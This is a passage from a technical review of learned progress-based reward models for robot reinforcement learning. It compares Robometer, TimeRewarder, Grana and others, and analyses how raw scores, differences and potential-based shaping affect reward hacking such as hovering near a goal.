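| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which all come from one type of robot, are too narrow to train on alone. However, the benchmark favours this conclusion because its other failures come from the same two methods as the artificial training examples, although people checked the labels. Training on artificial failures made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. The ablation does not show whether artificial failures help a model recognise real ones on other robots.

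### Comparing whole attempts

A failed attempt is hard to label frame by frame because the robot may progress, stall and regress. *Robometer* avoids such labels by training the model to compare two videos and predict which one better carries out the instruction. Failed attempts can then be used in training without progress values, as long as each is paired with a better attempt.

Liang and colleagues trained the model on more than a million recorded attempts from 21 types of robot, together with videos of people. Three kinds of comparison supply the training examples:

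- **Quality.** The model compares a successful attempt with a failed or less complete attempt at the same task.
- **Task.** It compares a video of the requested task with a video of another task, which receives a progress label of 0 throughout.
- **Direction.** It compares a clip with a version that runs partly or wholly backwards, as if the robot had undone its work.

The total loss is the sum of three parts:

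L = L(preference) + L(progress) + L(success)

The preference part covers the comparisons. For a successful video, the progress target at frame t of T is t/T, and the model predicts it with ten bins, as TimeRewarder does with 20. The success target is 1 at the final frame and 0 before it. Because some recordings continue after the task is done, Liang and colleagues inspected ten attempts from each data source to find where the task ended. They also cut every video to eight frames so the model could not use length as a sign of quality.

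Their ablation tested three versions of the model on attempts recorded in scenes absent from the training data:

| Training | Frame order in successful videos | Ranking of attempts | Average score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

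The ranking column gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model orders every pair of attempts correctly and 0 if it gets as many wrong as right. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.31 means the model orders about 66% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means 82%. Most of the improvement came before Liang and colleagues added any failed attempts. Real failures mattered more in a smaller experiment on LIBERO, where comparisons alone raised τ from 0.63 to 0.74 and adding 1,929 failed attempts raised it to 0.92.

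The frame-order column barely changes, so all three versions would score about equally on a test that used only successful videos. Liu and colleagues used this kind of test as evidence that TimeRewarder tracks progress on new videos. The test shows that the model has not simply memorised its training videos, but it doesn't measure how the model scores failures.

A reward model can learn to rank well without comparisons. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, trained a model on progress labels alone and reached an average τ of 0.688 on the same benchmark, against 0.655 for Robometer and 0.292 for Robometer's progress-only version. Their model had first learned from 200 tasks with more detailed progress labels, and without that stage it reached only 0.529. Better labels can therefore provide much of the improvement that Robometer gets from comparisons.

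### Labels that fall when the robot fails

Cao and colleagues have human annotators mark where each subtask ends and where the robot performs poorly or loses progress. A program converts these marks into a progress curve, so the annotators do not have to assign progress values. The curve rises more slowly while the robot performs poorly. If the robot loses progress, its progress on the current subtask drops to zero, but the completed subtasks still count.

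One task is assembling a model aeroplane in nine subtasks. If the robot has finished six and is halfway through inserting a screw, its progress is 6.5/9, or about 0.72. If it drops the screw, its progress falls to 6/9, or about 0.67, and rises again as it retries. A label based on time would have kept rising throughout.

Annotation took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes when people assigned progress values directly. Reviewers accepted 90% of the annotations without changes, against 76% for direct scoring.

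To test the labels separately from their own model, Cao and colleagues retrained Robometer on two assembly tasks, once with its original type of label and once with theirs. With the new labels, Robometer scored a well-executed moment above a poorly executed one in 83.8% of cases on the aeroplane, up from 63.9%, and in 87.0% on a model car, up from 76.0%. Its scores also fell and recovered around marked failures more often. These tests are biased towards the new labels because they measure features the labels were designed to include, but they still show that Robometer's network can represent setbacks when trained on labels that include them.

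The method also requires an ordered list of subtasks and assumes that completed subtasks stay complete. If the robot knocks off a wing while inserting the screw, the wing still counts towards the labelled progress.

### Which failures the model has learned from

Reversed and shortened videos contain only situations that occurred during successful attempts. A video of a robot lifting a ball, played backwards, shows the robot lowering it under control, but not the ball slipping out and rolling away. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that altered videos of successes cannot replace the failures that robots actually produce.

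One study compared three reward models with people's rankings of real robot attempts: one trained on altered successes, a general vision-language model without special training, and a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress. The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52–62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one example, the robot was told to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models still gave the attempt high scores.

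This decline does not prove the argument, because tool use may be harder to judge for reasons unrelated to a lack of failure examples. A second test provides more direct evidence. When Tian and colleagues added videos of real failures to the general model's prompt, its rankings moved closer to people's and it made fewer serious errors in the robot's favour.

Even real failures help only if they include the relevant kind. Robometer's comparisons between tasks should teach it to reject a robot that handles the wrong object, unless the two videos show different scenes. The model can then pick the right video from the objects present, the same shortcut that Alakuijala and colleagues tested for. In the drawer task, where the right and wrong drawers are in the same picture, Luo and colleagues found that a success outscored a wrong-drawer failure only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.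 RoboReward avoids the shortcut by changing the instruction while keeping the video the same, but training on its scores also increased wrong-drawer failures.

A simulator can supply many kinds of failure with exact labels. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) used simulated data to train a small model to reproduce hand-written rewards from two camera images and an instruction. The researchers recorded expert and random behaviour on 24 simulated tasks, and trained the model to put pairs of moments in the same order as the hand-written reward. For pairs whose rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range, the model chose the right order more than 80% of the time. Training requires a hand-written reward, and the model learns any faults in it.

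### What the images leave out

Some failures are hard for the model to recognise because they barely appear in its input. Eight frames spread evenly over a 300-step attempt are about 43 steps apart, so a brief collision can fall between two of them. When Robometer scores every step, its input always includes the current frame, so the collision can lower the score when it happens but have no effect on later scores.

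Camera images also do not show how firmly the gripper holds an object or how hard it presses. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may miss problems with grip or force until they become visible. Krack and colleagues similarly report that their model cannot identify the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper.

More frames and larger models could help, but they slow down scoring. Cao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model takes about 0.16 seconds per score on a data-centre GPU, so scoring 200,000 steps one at a time would take nearly nine hours. GPT-6, which they also tested as a progress model, took about 42 seconds per score and would need 96 days for the same steps.

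### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what data are available and which failures the robot is likely to produce.

| Method | Failures in the training data | Reasons to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeRewarder | None, only reversed successes | Needs only successful videos of the task and scores every step | Needs a new model for each task and confuses moments that look alike |
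| Video-Language Critic | Simulated attempts with random actions | Covers many tasks and does not assume steady progress | Can match objects instead of judging actions |
| RoboReward | Changed instructions, shortened videos and real failures from one type of robot | Is ready to use and has a scale that people can check | Gives one score per episode |
| Robometer | Real failures, other tasks and reversed clips | Is ready to use, scores every step and can learn from unlabelled failures | Labels successes by time and can accept the wrong object |
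| Grana | Real attempts with marked errors and recoveries | Suits long tasks with setbacks and retries | Needs human annotation and an ordered list of subtasks |
| Rewarding DINO | Random behaviour in a simulator | Has exact labels for failures and is small | Needs a hand-written reward and copies its faults |

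## Turning a progress score into a reward

Before a robot can train on a progress score, Φ, the designer has to convert it into a reward for each step. Researchers do this in different ways, and the choice can change which behaviour earns the most, even when every score is correct. Let s be the state before a step and s′ the state after it. The three main conversions are:

- **Raw score:** r = Φ(s′)
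- **Plain difference:** r = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
- **Potential-based shaping:** r = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The table compares their returns for four attempts, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 200 steps. Φ starts at 0, and success ends the episode. The shaping columns count Φ as 0 after the episode ends, which is necessary.

| Attempt | Raw score | Plain difference | Shaping alone | Shaping plus 1 for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
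| Gains 0.02 per step and finishes at step 50 | 18.5 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Gains 0.01 per step and finishes at step 100 | 26.8 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Gains 0.02 per step up to 0.9, then hovers until step 200 | 60.7 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Paying the score itself

When the raw score is used as the reward, the robot collects the most by not finishing. Without discounting, the attempt that finishes at step 50 collects 25.5 and the one that hovers at 0.9 collects 160.2. Discounting narrows the gap, but a success bonus would still have to exceed about 69 to reverse it. Among the successful attempts, the slower one also collects more. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives hovering as an example of reward hacking in pick-and-place tasks, where a robot may learn to hold an object close to its target without putting it down.

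The problem arises because the rewards are positive and the episode ends on success. If the episode continued and gave a reward of 1 for every step after success, finishing at step 50 would give a return of 65.6, slightly more than hovering. A penalty of 1 per step also works, because hovering at 0.9 then gives a net reward of −0.1 per step, and finishing ends these losses. Robometer's training recipe combines the progress score with a step penalty, so it discourages hovering if the penalty is large enough.

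*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the raw score. It divides a task into K stages and gives a reward of (k + p)/K at each step, where k is the number of completed stages and p is the progress within the current one. A successful step receives 1. With four stages, a robot 60% of the way through the last one receives 0.9 per step. The method learned faster and succeeded more often than several alternatives across 14 simulated tasks, so this conversion does not always ruin training.

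In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding the change in progress instead of the accumulated score raised software agents' completion rate on multi-step visual tasks by 3.2 percentage points. The gain is modest given how strongly the accumulated score favours waiting. With ten subgoals and 32 actions, an agent that reaches nine subgoals immediately and then does nothing accumulates a score of 28.8, while one that completes all ten at a steady pace accumulates 16.5.

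### Paying the change in the score

As with the hand-written drawer reward, undiscounted differences in score add up to the final score minus the initial one, so the robot gets no reward for waiting. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, rewards changes for this reason. A fitted bulb stays in its socket, so rewarding that state at every step would give the robot more reward for waiting until time ran out. When only changes are rewarded, progress on fitting the new bulb can add at most 10 to the return, however long the episode lasts.

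Rewarding the difference between successive scores also reduces the effect of scoring errors. Chen and colleagues show that only the errors in the first and last scores affect the undiscounted sum of differences. If every score is within 0.05 of the truth, that sum is off by at most 0.1, whereas the sum of raw scores over 200 steps could be off by 10.

Most learning algorithms do discount, however, and then the differences no longer cancel exactly. Over n steps, the return is

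G = (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(Φ₃ − Φ₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁)

Each score between the first and the last appears twice. Φ₂, for example, appears as +γΦ₂ and as −γ²Φ₂, which leaves (1 − γ)γΦ₂. Collecting these terms gives

G = −Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²Φₙ₋₁) + γⁿ⁻¹Φₙ

The middle term is 1 − γ times the discounted sum of the raw scores, so the plain difference contains a small amount of the raw-score reward.

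### The semantic trap

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robo-Dopamine* that this leftover term makes the plain difference unsafe. As the number of steps grows without limit, the last term shrinks to zero. The first term depends only on the starting state, so maximising the return means maximising the discounted sum of scores. Tan and colleagues conclude that the robot benefits from reaching a high-scoring state and staying there instead of risking an attempt to finish. They call this the *semantic trap*.

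The derivation is correct for an episode that never ends, but success usually ends the episode, and then the last term matters. For the attempt that finishes at step 50, it contributes 0.61 of the total return of 0.79. This is also exactly what the robot would have received by holding a score of 1 forever, because

(1 − γ)(γⁿ⁻¹ + γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + …) = γⁿ⁻¹

Ending the episode therefore doesn't reduce the robot's return, as it does with the raw score. If progress only rises between the robot's current state and success, the robot cannot earn more by stalling there than by finishing, because each further gain adds to the return and stalling adds nothing.

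Stalling can win when finishing requires a setback. Suppose a robot has pushed a peg most of the way into a hole at a slight angle, and the score is 0.9. To finish, it must pull the peg out, which lowers the score to 0.5, and insert it again, which raises the score to 1. If the rise of 0.5 comes 30 steps after the fall of 0.4, the manoeuvre is worth

−0.4 + 0.5 × 0.99³⁰ = −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.74 = −0.03

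Leaving the peg where it is gives a reward of 0, so the robot should leave it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the manoeuvre has a negative return if the progress score rises more than 22 steps after it falls. With γ = 0.98, the limit is 11 steps.

A route that fails can also earn more than one that succeeds, even without setbacks. In the table, quickly reaching 0.9 and stopping earns 0.73, while finishing slowly at step 100 earns 0.63. A robot choosing between the two would therefore take the fast route to a dead end over the slow route to success.

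A success reward weakens the trap considerably. If finishing gives an extra reward of 1, reinserting the peg is worth 0.71 instead of −0.03, and the slow finish is worth 1.00, compared with 0.73 for the dead end. The trap is therefore mainly a danger when the progress score is the only reward, or when the success reward is small or comes very late.

Tan and colleagues tested their argument on three real-robot tasks. When they removed potential-based shaping, average success fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. They report that the robots reached nearly finished states and stayed there. At the discount factor they used on real robots, γ = 0.98, slow recoveries lower the return under the plain difference, and precise tasks such as inserting a block often need them. However, a success reward of 1 would keep the peg manoeuvre worthwhile for delays of up to 65 steps. The plain difference also gives 0 for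 standing still, whereas shaping gives a small penalty, which could get a stalled robot moving again even if both reward the same final behaviour. The fall in success is strong evidence that the conversion matters, but it does not prove that the trap is the cause.

The plain difference is still in use. Cao and colleagues apply it to recorded robot data, summing discounted differences over short sequences of actions. Their scoring makes large drops unlikely because completed subtasks keep their credit. In the aeroplane task, removing a half-inserted screw lowers the score by only 0.06, and then inserting it fully raises the score by 0.11. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward would be positive even if the gain came 68 steps later.

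### Potential-based shaping

Multiplying the new score by γ removes the leftover term. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this form of shaping, in which a function Φ, called the *potential*, assigns a number to every state. The robot receives its original reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over n steps, the discounted sum of F is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦₙ − Φₙ₋₁)

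Now γΦ₁ cancels −γΦ₁, γ²Φ₂ cancels −γ²Φ₂, and so on. This is called a telescoping sum, and only its two ends remain:

γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀

If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, γⁿΦₙ shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, setting the final potential to zero has the same effect. In both cases, the shaping adds −Φ₀ to the return, whatever the robot does.

The same calculation works from any state in the episode. Let Q(s, a) be the expected original return after taking action a in state s and then following some policy. With shaping, it becomes

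Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted amount is the same for every action in that state, so the best action stays the best, and shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that the formula holds for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping reward gives this guarantee in every environment.

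The difference from the plain version is easier to see if F is rewritten as

F = (Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The robot receives the plain difference in score minus a small penalty proportional to its current score. With γ = 0.99, a robot hovering at 0.9 loses 0.009 per step. In the peg example, these penalties continue while the peg is stuck and eventually cancel the reward the robot received for reaching 0.9.

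### When the guarantee holds

The proof holds even if Φ is inaccurate, as long as several implementation details are right. A bad potential can slow learning by rewarding unhelpful steps, but it cannot change which policies are best.

**The potential must be zero when the episode ends.** *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that the guarantee can otherwise fail, because the robot's actions determine where the episode ends and therefore affect γⁿΦₙ. In one example, a robot chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If these potentials are not set to zero, the second state gives a higher total return for any γ above about 0.1.

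This can happen with an ordinary time limit. Suppose one policy succeeds in 40% of episodes and ends the rest with a score of 0, while another always ends at 0.9 without succeeding. Success gives a reward of 1, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If the final potentials are kept, the first policy averages 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8, counting both the success reward and the final potential, and the second gets 0.9. If the final potentials are set to zero, they get 0.4 and 0.

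The correct rule can look strange in a training log. A robot that succeeds from a score of 0.98 receives −0.98 in shaping on its last step along with 1 for success, a total of only 0.02. A robot that runs out of time at 0.9 receives −0.9. *Event2Reward* follows this rule by giving final states a potential of zero. (Some algorithms estimate the return the robot would have received after the time limit. They treat the last state as an ordinary one, so it can keep its potential.)

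Setting the last *shaping reward* to zero is a different rule and does not solve the problem. Grześ first proposed this rule and later showed that it leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the sum. *AtomicRL* (2026) uses it for both successes and timeouts, so a robot whose progress score is hovering at 0.9 when time runs out keeps almost all of its unearned reward. The method also gradually reduces the shaping during training, which should limit the effect.

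**The shaping formula must use the same discount factor γ as the learning algorithm.** The plain difference breaks this rule because it is the shaping formula with γ = 1.

The score the robot receives for arriving in a state must equal the score it gives up on leaving, so that the two cancel. If a model scores each state twice and produces different scores, part of the difference stays in the return. *AtomicRL* avoids this by storing each score and reusing it at the next step.

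**Negative rewards must stay negative**, because raising them to zero removes the penalty for lost progress. If closing the drawer carried no penalty in the drawer task, a robot could move it back and forth between 10 mm and 20 mm and collect the reward for opening it 38 times in 75 decisions, for a total of about 7. Opening the drawer properly earns 0.81.

### Why shaping cannot define the task

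Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't change the task. But on its own it gives the robot no reason to prefer one policy to another, so another reward has to specify the task. This is why the "shaping alone" column in the table contains only zeros.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues on unhackable rewards has two safe cases, and shaping can produce either one. Adding shaping to the success signal preserves the ranking of all policies. Using shaping alone gives every policy the same score, so a robot can neither hack the reward nor learn the task from it.

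If a robot does learn a task from shaping alone, the implementation has probably broken the guarantee. A likely cause is failing to set the final potential to zero. The return is then γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀, which favours ending quickly with a high score. In the table's example, finishing at step 50 would earn 0.61 and hovering would earn 0.12. That may be a sensible objective, but without the guarantee it depends on the accuracy of Φ.

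The guarantee also covers only the reward that the shaping is added to. Xu and colleagues say that their shaping method eliminates reward hacking by construction, but this is true only if the underlying success signal is correct. Tan and colleagues use the progress score both for shaping and as the success signal, giving a success reward of 1 whenever the score reaches 0.95. Shaping then preserves the policies that are best at reaching a score of 0.95, even if they do so by exploiting the model's errors instead of completing the task.

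Shaping can still speed up learning, because a critic that has not yet learned to predict the later penalties responds to the immediate reward for progress, which helps the robot explore. Algorithms that compare whole-episode returns do not get this benefit. If GRPO uses total returns, for example, shaping adds the same −Φ₀ to every attempt in a group, so a group of eight failures still gives the policy no learning signal.

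Xu and colleagues describe a related problem they call *potential collapse*, in which a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets nearly the same return as one that never touched it. They argue that this makes it hard for the critic to assign credit for partial success, so they add milestones that preserve some credit after a late failure. If the objective is task success alone, however, the two attempts should get the same return because both failed, and giving credit for the dropped object changes that objective.

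*Tev* (2026), a method for training software agents, makes this change by design. It rewards partial progress so that failed attempts at the same task receive different returns. It also scores every successful attempt above every failed one, which keeps the best possible attempts the same.

That condition does not guarantee the right ranking of imperfect policies. If success scores 1, a policy that succeeds in 40% of attempts and otherwise scores 0 averages 0.4, while one that always stops at 0.9 averages 0.9. Chen and colleagues derive a limit on how misleading such averages can be. If the final subgoal is worth a share α of the total, then

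success rate ≥ 1 − (1 − average return)/α

With ten equal subgoals, α is 0.1. An average return of 0.95 then means that at least half of the episodes succeed, but a policy can average 0.9 without ever succeeding.

### Rewards for going in circles

The oldest well-known failure of reward shaping comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), whom Klassen quotes. They trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned a reward on part of every lap.

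A potential prevents this because the robot loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. Chen and colleagues prove that, without discounting, differences are the only rewards based on progress scores that pay nothing around every loop. Let F(x, y) be the reward for moving from score x to score y, and define h(x) as F(0, x). The proof needs three loops:

1. Staying at 0 must pay nothing, so F(0, 0) = 0.
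2. Going from 0 to x and back must pay nothing, so F(x, 0) = −h(x).
3. Going from 0 to x, then to y and back to 0 must pay nothing, so h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0.

Rearranging the last equation gives F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x), which is a difference in potential. The argument also works for a model that compares two camera frames, with any fixed frame replacing the score 0. Such a model is safe from every loop only if its output always equals the difference between two single-frame scores.

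TimeRewarder, which learns the signed distance between pairs of video frames, has no such guarantee. Liu and colleagues cite the discounted formula

r = V(oₜ) − γV(oₜ₊₁)

where V is the remaining distance to the goal from camera frame oₜ. This is potential-based shaping with Φ = −V. But the reward they use in training is the model's predicted distance between neighbouring frames, without γ and without a separate score for each frame. The proof of Ng and colleagues therefore does not apply to it.

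Perfect predictions would add up to zero around any loop. Training on reversed pairs teaches the model that going from one frame to another and back should add up to zero, but the training loss doesn't require this of longer loops. Suppose the model predicts +0.02 from frame A to frame B, +0.02 from B to C, and −0.03 from C back to A. Each lap would earn a reward of 0.01, so a robot that circled for 198 steps would collect 0.66, about two-thirds of the progress reward for a complete demonstration. Liu and colleagues expect loops to receive low or negative rewards, and most may, but reinforcement learning favours the loops that the model overvalues.

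One remedy is to turn the comparisons into a score for each frame and reward the robot for the change in score from one frame to the next. The simplest version scores every frame by comparing it with the first one. Its errors cancel when the robot loops back to an earlier state, but it did worse than TimeRewarder in Liu and colleagues' ablations.

Tan and colleagues combine both approaches. Their model also compares pairs of images, and they average three estimates of progress, made from the previous state, the start and the goal. The estimate from the previous state can drift. Suppose the score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the robot then returns to where it was. The score should fall by a sixth, back to 0.5, but if the model predicts a fall of only a tenth, it ends at 0.54. The other two estimates help correct this error. On the three real-robot tasks, averaging all three gave 85.0% success,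 compared with 70.0% using only the previous state, 65.7% using only the start and 62.5% using only the goal. Drift cannot build up in the shaping reward, because that reward is a difference between stored scores, but it could still raise the score above 0.95 and trigger the success reward for a task the robot has not finished.

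## Training with and without the true success signal

The only way to find out whether a learned dense reward is worth building is to train robots with it. A full test would train them on the same task in four ways: with the success signal alone, with a hand-written reward, with the learned reward alone, and with the learned reward added to the success signal. The combined reward is worth using only if it beats the success signal alone. If it also beats the hand-written reward, nobody needs to write one. Training with the learned reward alone is necessary to find out whether robots can learn without the true success signal. Published comparisons usually cover two or three of the four.

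### TimeRewarder and the hand-written reward

Liu and colleagues trained robots on ten Meta-World tasks, including pressing a button, opening a drawer and putting a basketball in a basket. They used DrQ-v2, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer as SAC does but takes camera images as input. They gave each robot 200,000 steps to learn one task and ran each experiment eight times. The reward at each step was TimeRewarder's progress estimate plus a bonus for success.

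With this sum, robots learned faster than with Meta-World's hand-written reward and succeeded more often on nine of the ten tasks. TimeRewarder also outperformed six other learned rewards on nine tasks. Liu and colleagues gave all six a success bonus as well, so the bonus cannot explain TimeRewarder's lead.

The bonus might explain part of the lead over the hand-written reward. Liu and colleagues treat the hand-written reward as a separate reference and do not make clear whether the robots trained on it also received the bonus. This matters less if the study used Meta-World's newer formulas, which already give the highest reward at success.

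The experiment also has no robots trained on the success signal alone, so it does not directly measure how much TimeRewarder adds to that signal. Two of the competing rewards, which score how closely the robot's video matches a demonstration, did poorly even with the success bonus. This suggests that the bonus does not make these tasks easy, although a misleading dense reward could also have held those robots back.

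### How much a success is worth

When two rewards are added together, their relative size determines what the robot learns to do. Liu and colleagues set the success weight α so that the reward for one successful step is ten times the largest progress reward seen early in training. This rule adjusts to the scale of each learned reward, so they could use it for all the methods they compared.

Suppose the largest early reward is 0.03, so α is 0.3. If TimeRewarder's predictions are accurate, the progress rewards over a complete attempt add up to 1. A robot that stops at 90% progress receives 0.9, and one that finishes receives 1.3 by its first successful step. The 0.3 success bonus is smaller than the total progress reward but three times the 0.1 reward for the last tenth of progress.

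Going from 90% progress to completion gives a reward of 0.4 with the bonus and 0.1 without it. If the episode continues after success, the robot receives the bonus again at each step that still counts as successful. Liu and colleagues tried several values of α and found that the choice made little difference.

Alakuijala and colleagues gave success much more weight than the learned reward when they trained robots with Video-Language Critic. They subtracted each episode's first score so that every episode started at zero, rescaled the learned reward to keep its variance steady, and multiplied the success signal by 50. With γ = 0.99, the rescaled reward has a spread of about 0.01 per step, so even 500 steps at 0.01 add up to only 5.

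This method uses the score itself as the reward, rather than the change in score, which can encourage the robot to hover near the goal. A large success term is therefore a sensible precaution. Alakuijala and colleagues set this term to 50 so that a success could override the learned reward. Three other settings, in which success counted for 100 to 1,000 times as much as the learned reward, also worked quite well.

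### When the hand-written reward already works

Alakuijala and colleagues did train robots on the success signal alone. They used SAC on 25 Meta-World tasks, with five runs per task. The reward model watched video, but the policy received exact object positions from the simulator. For each task, they recorded how many steps the hand-written reward needed to reach 98% success, and compared the other rewards at that point:

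| Reward | 12 easier tasks | 13 harder tasks | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal alone | 53% | 62% | 58% |
| Success plus a learned reward trained on real-robot videos | 54% | 72% | 63% |
| Success plus a learned reward trained on Meta-World videos | 65% | 91% | 78% |
| Hand-written reward | At least 98% | At least 98% | At least 98% |

The easier tasks show lower success rates because the hand-written reward solves them sooner, which leaves the other rewards less time.

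Adding the learned reward trained on Meta-World videos to the success signal raised the success rate by 20 points, but left it 20 points below that of the hand-written reward. The comparison favours the hand-written reward because it includes only tasks which that reward can solve within 800,000 steps, and ends when that reward has solved them. A learned reward that reached 100% much earlier would therefore show a lead of at most two points.

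Liu and colleagues stopped training at 200,000 steps on every task. With SAC, policies trained on the hand-written reward needed between 240,000 and 800,000 steps on the 13 harder tasks, even though they had exact object positions. TimeRewarder may therefore have outperformed the hand-written reward because training stopped before the policies using the hand-written reward had finished learning. The result is good evidence that robots learn faster with TimeRewarder, but weaker evidence that they end up performing better.

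The real-robot reward model was trained on nearly 700,000 episodes, almost none of them with the robot that Meta-World simulates. It added only 5 points, about the size of the reported errors. Most of the gain therefore depended on videos from the simulator.

A separate test covered six tasks absent from the reward model's training videos. Success averaged 72% with Video-Language Critic and 41% with the success signal alone. Alakuijala and colleagues also trained robots on the success signal plus rewards from older models. With two of these, Voltron and R3M, success averaged 29% and 16%, so adding a learned reward to a true success signal can lower a robot's success rate.

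The choice of baseline can change the apparent size of a gain even more. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used PPO, an algorithm that learns only from recent attempts, to fine-tune a pretrained policy for navigation and mobile manipulation. Success rose by up to 56 percentage points over the pretrained policy, but it exceeded that of the best competing fine-tuning methods by at most 5 points on familiar kinds of task and 10 on unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning may therefore be able to achieve much of the 56-point gain without this particular dense reward.

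The method also uses a vision-language model's progress estimates only during a short warm-up, to give the critic a good starting point. For the rest of training, the dense reward comes from how certain the policy is of its actions. The result therefore provides little evidence about rewarding progress throughout training.

### Adding the learned reward to different signals

*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from *CriticHack*, added the same learned reward to the success signal in one experiment and to the hand-written reward in another. The method compares videos of the robot, taken from four directions, with a written description of the task, and uses the results to train a small network that scores the simulator's state. The robot gets more reward as the scores of its states approach those in its ten best-matching earlier sequences.

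The experiments used TQC, a relative of SAC that estimates returns more conservatively. They covered ten Meta-World tasks, training robots for a million steps with five runs per task.

| Task | Hand-written reward | Learned plus hand-written | Learned plus success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Unplugging a peg | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Pushing an object past a wall | 10% | 60% | 30% |
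| Pushing a block backwards | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Pulling with a stick | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Pushing to a target | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Placing an object on a shelf | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Three other tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all ten | 44% | 54% | 51% |

The averages suggest that the success signal and a learned reward can together match the hand-written reward. But the combination worked very well on some tasks and never succeeded on four others, which the averages don't show.

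The last two columns both use a learned reward, so the difference between them comes from the signal combined with it. Replacing the hand-written reward with the success signal raised the success rate on hammering from 20% to 90% but lowered it on pushing a block backwards from 50% to 0%. The hand-written reward seems to hinder hammering but to be necessary for pushing the block backwards. No robots were trained on the success signal alone, so it is unknown how much the learned reward contributed to the 90%.

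Results for individual tasks are also unstable. The learned and hand-written rewards together gave 80% success on hammering when the policies received camera images, but 20% when they received the simulator's state. Luo, Zhang and colleagues also tested three values to choose the learned reward's weight, an advantage that the hand-written reward alone did not have.

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained SAC on eight Meta-World tasks for a million steps, with five runs each. They divided each task into stages and described each stage with a sentence and a target image. The reward measured how well the current camera image matched the sentence, and a filter suppressed scores no higher than those common in the first 10,000 steps. Robots trained this way did as well as those trained on the hand-written reward on tasks such as pressing a button and closing a window, and better on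 pushing an object and opening a door.

Zhou and colleagues' reward formula adds the learned term to a reward of 1 for success, and they trained a competing method with the same formula. This conflicts with their description of the robots as "relying solely on learned visual–semantic signals". The formula is probably more accurate, which would make this another case of a learned reward assisting a true success signal. The target images, which people collected from the simulator, also helped, though images from an AI model worked about as well in a separate test.

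Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, kept the hand-written reward in their main experiments. Their method, GenReward, generates a video of a robot doing the task. It rewards the robot for behaviour that resembles the video and for actions likely to lead to one of the video's key frames. They trained with DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and trains the policy inside it. When the task was to place an object on a shelf, the average return rose from 154 with the hand-written reward alone to 814 with GenReward.

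A higher return does not necessarily mean more successes. Episodes lasted 256 steps, so a return of 814 averages about 3 per step. Under Meta-World's newer reward formulas, which give up to 10 per step, a robot could collect that much without completing the task.

The size of the gain is also hard to explain. GenReward computes its learned terms only every 128 steps, or about twice per episode. The video term has a weight of 0.01 and its similarity score cannot exceed 1, so it adds at most 0.02 to an episode's return. The key-frame term has no such limit and may contribute more to the gain. Wang, Wu and colleagues average over ten episodes but do not give the number of training runs, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the gain.

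Another GenReward experiment is described as sparse, but it gives a reward every 64 steps, which is not a success signal. A smaller experiment used a true success reward of 0 or 1 on a reaching task with limited training. The success signal alone gave 25% success, and adding GenReward raised this to 85%. Reaching is among the easiest manipulation tasks, so this result may not extend to grasping or assembly.

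### Removing the success signal

When Liu and colleagues removed the success bonus, no run succeeded within 200,000 steps, although the robots completed parts of the tasks.

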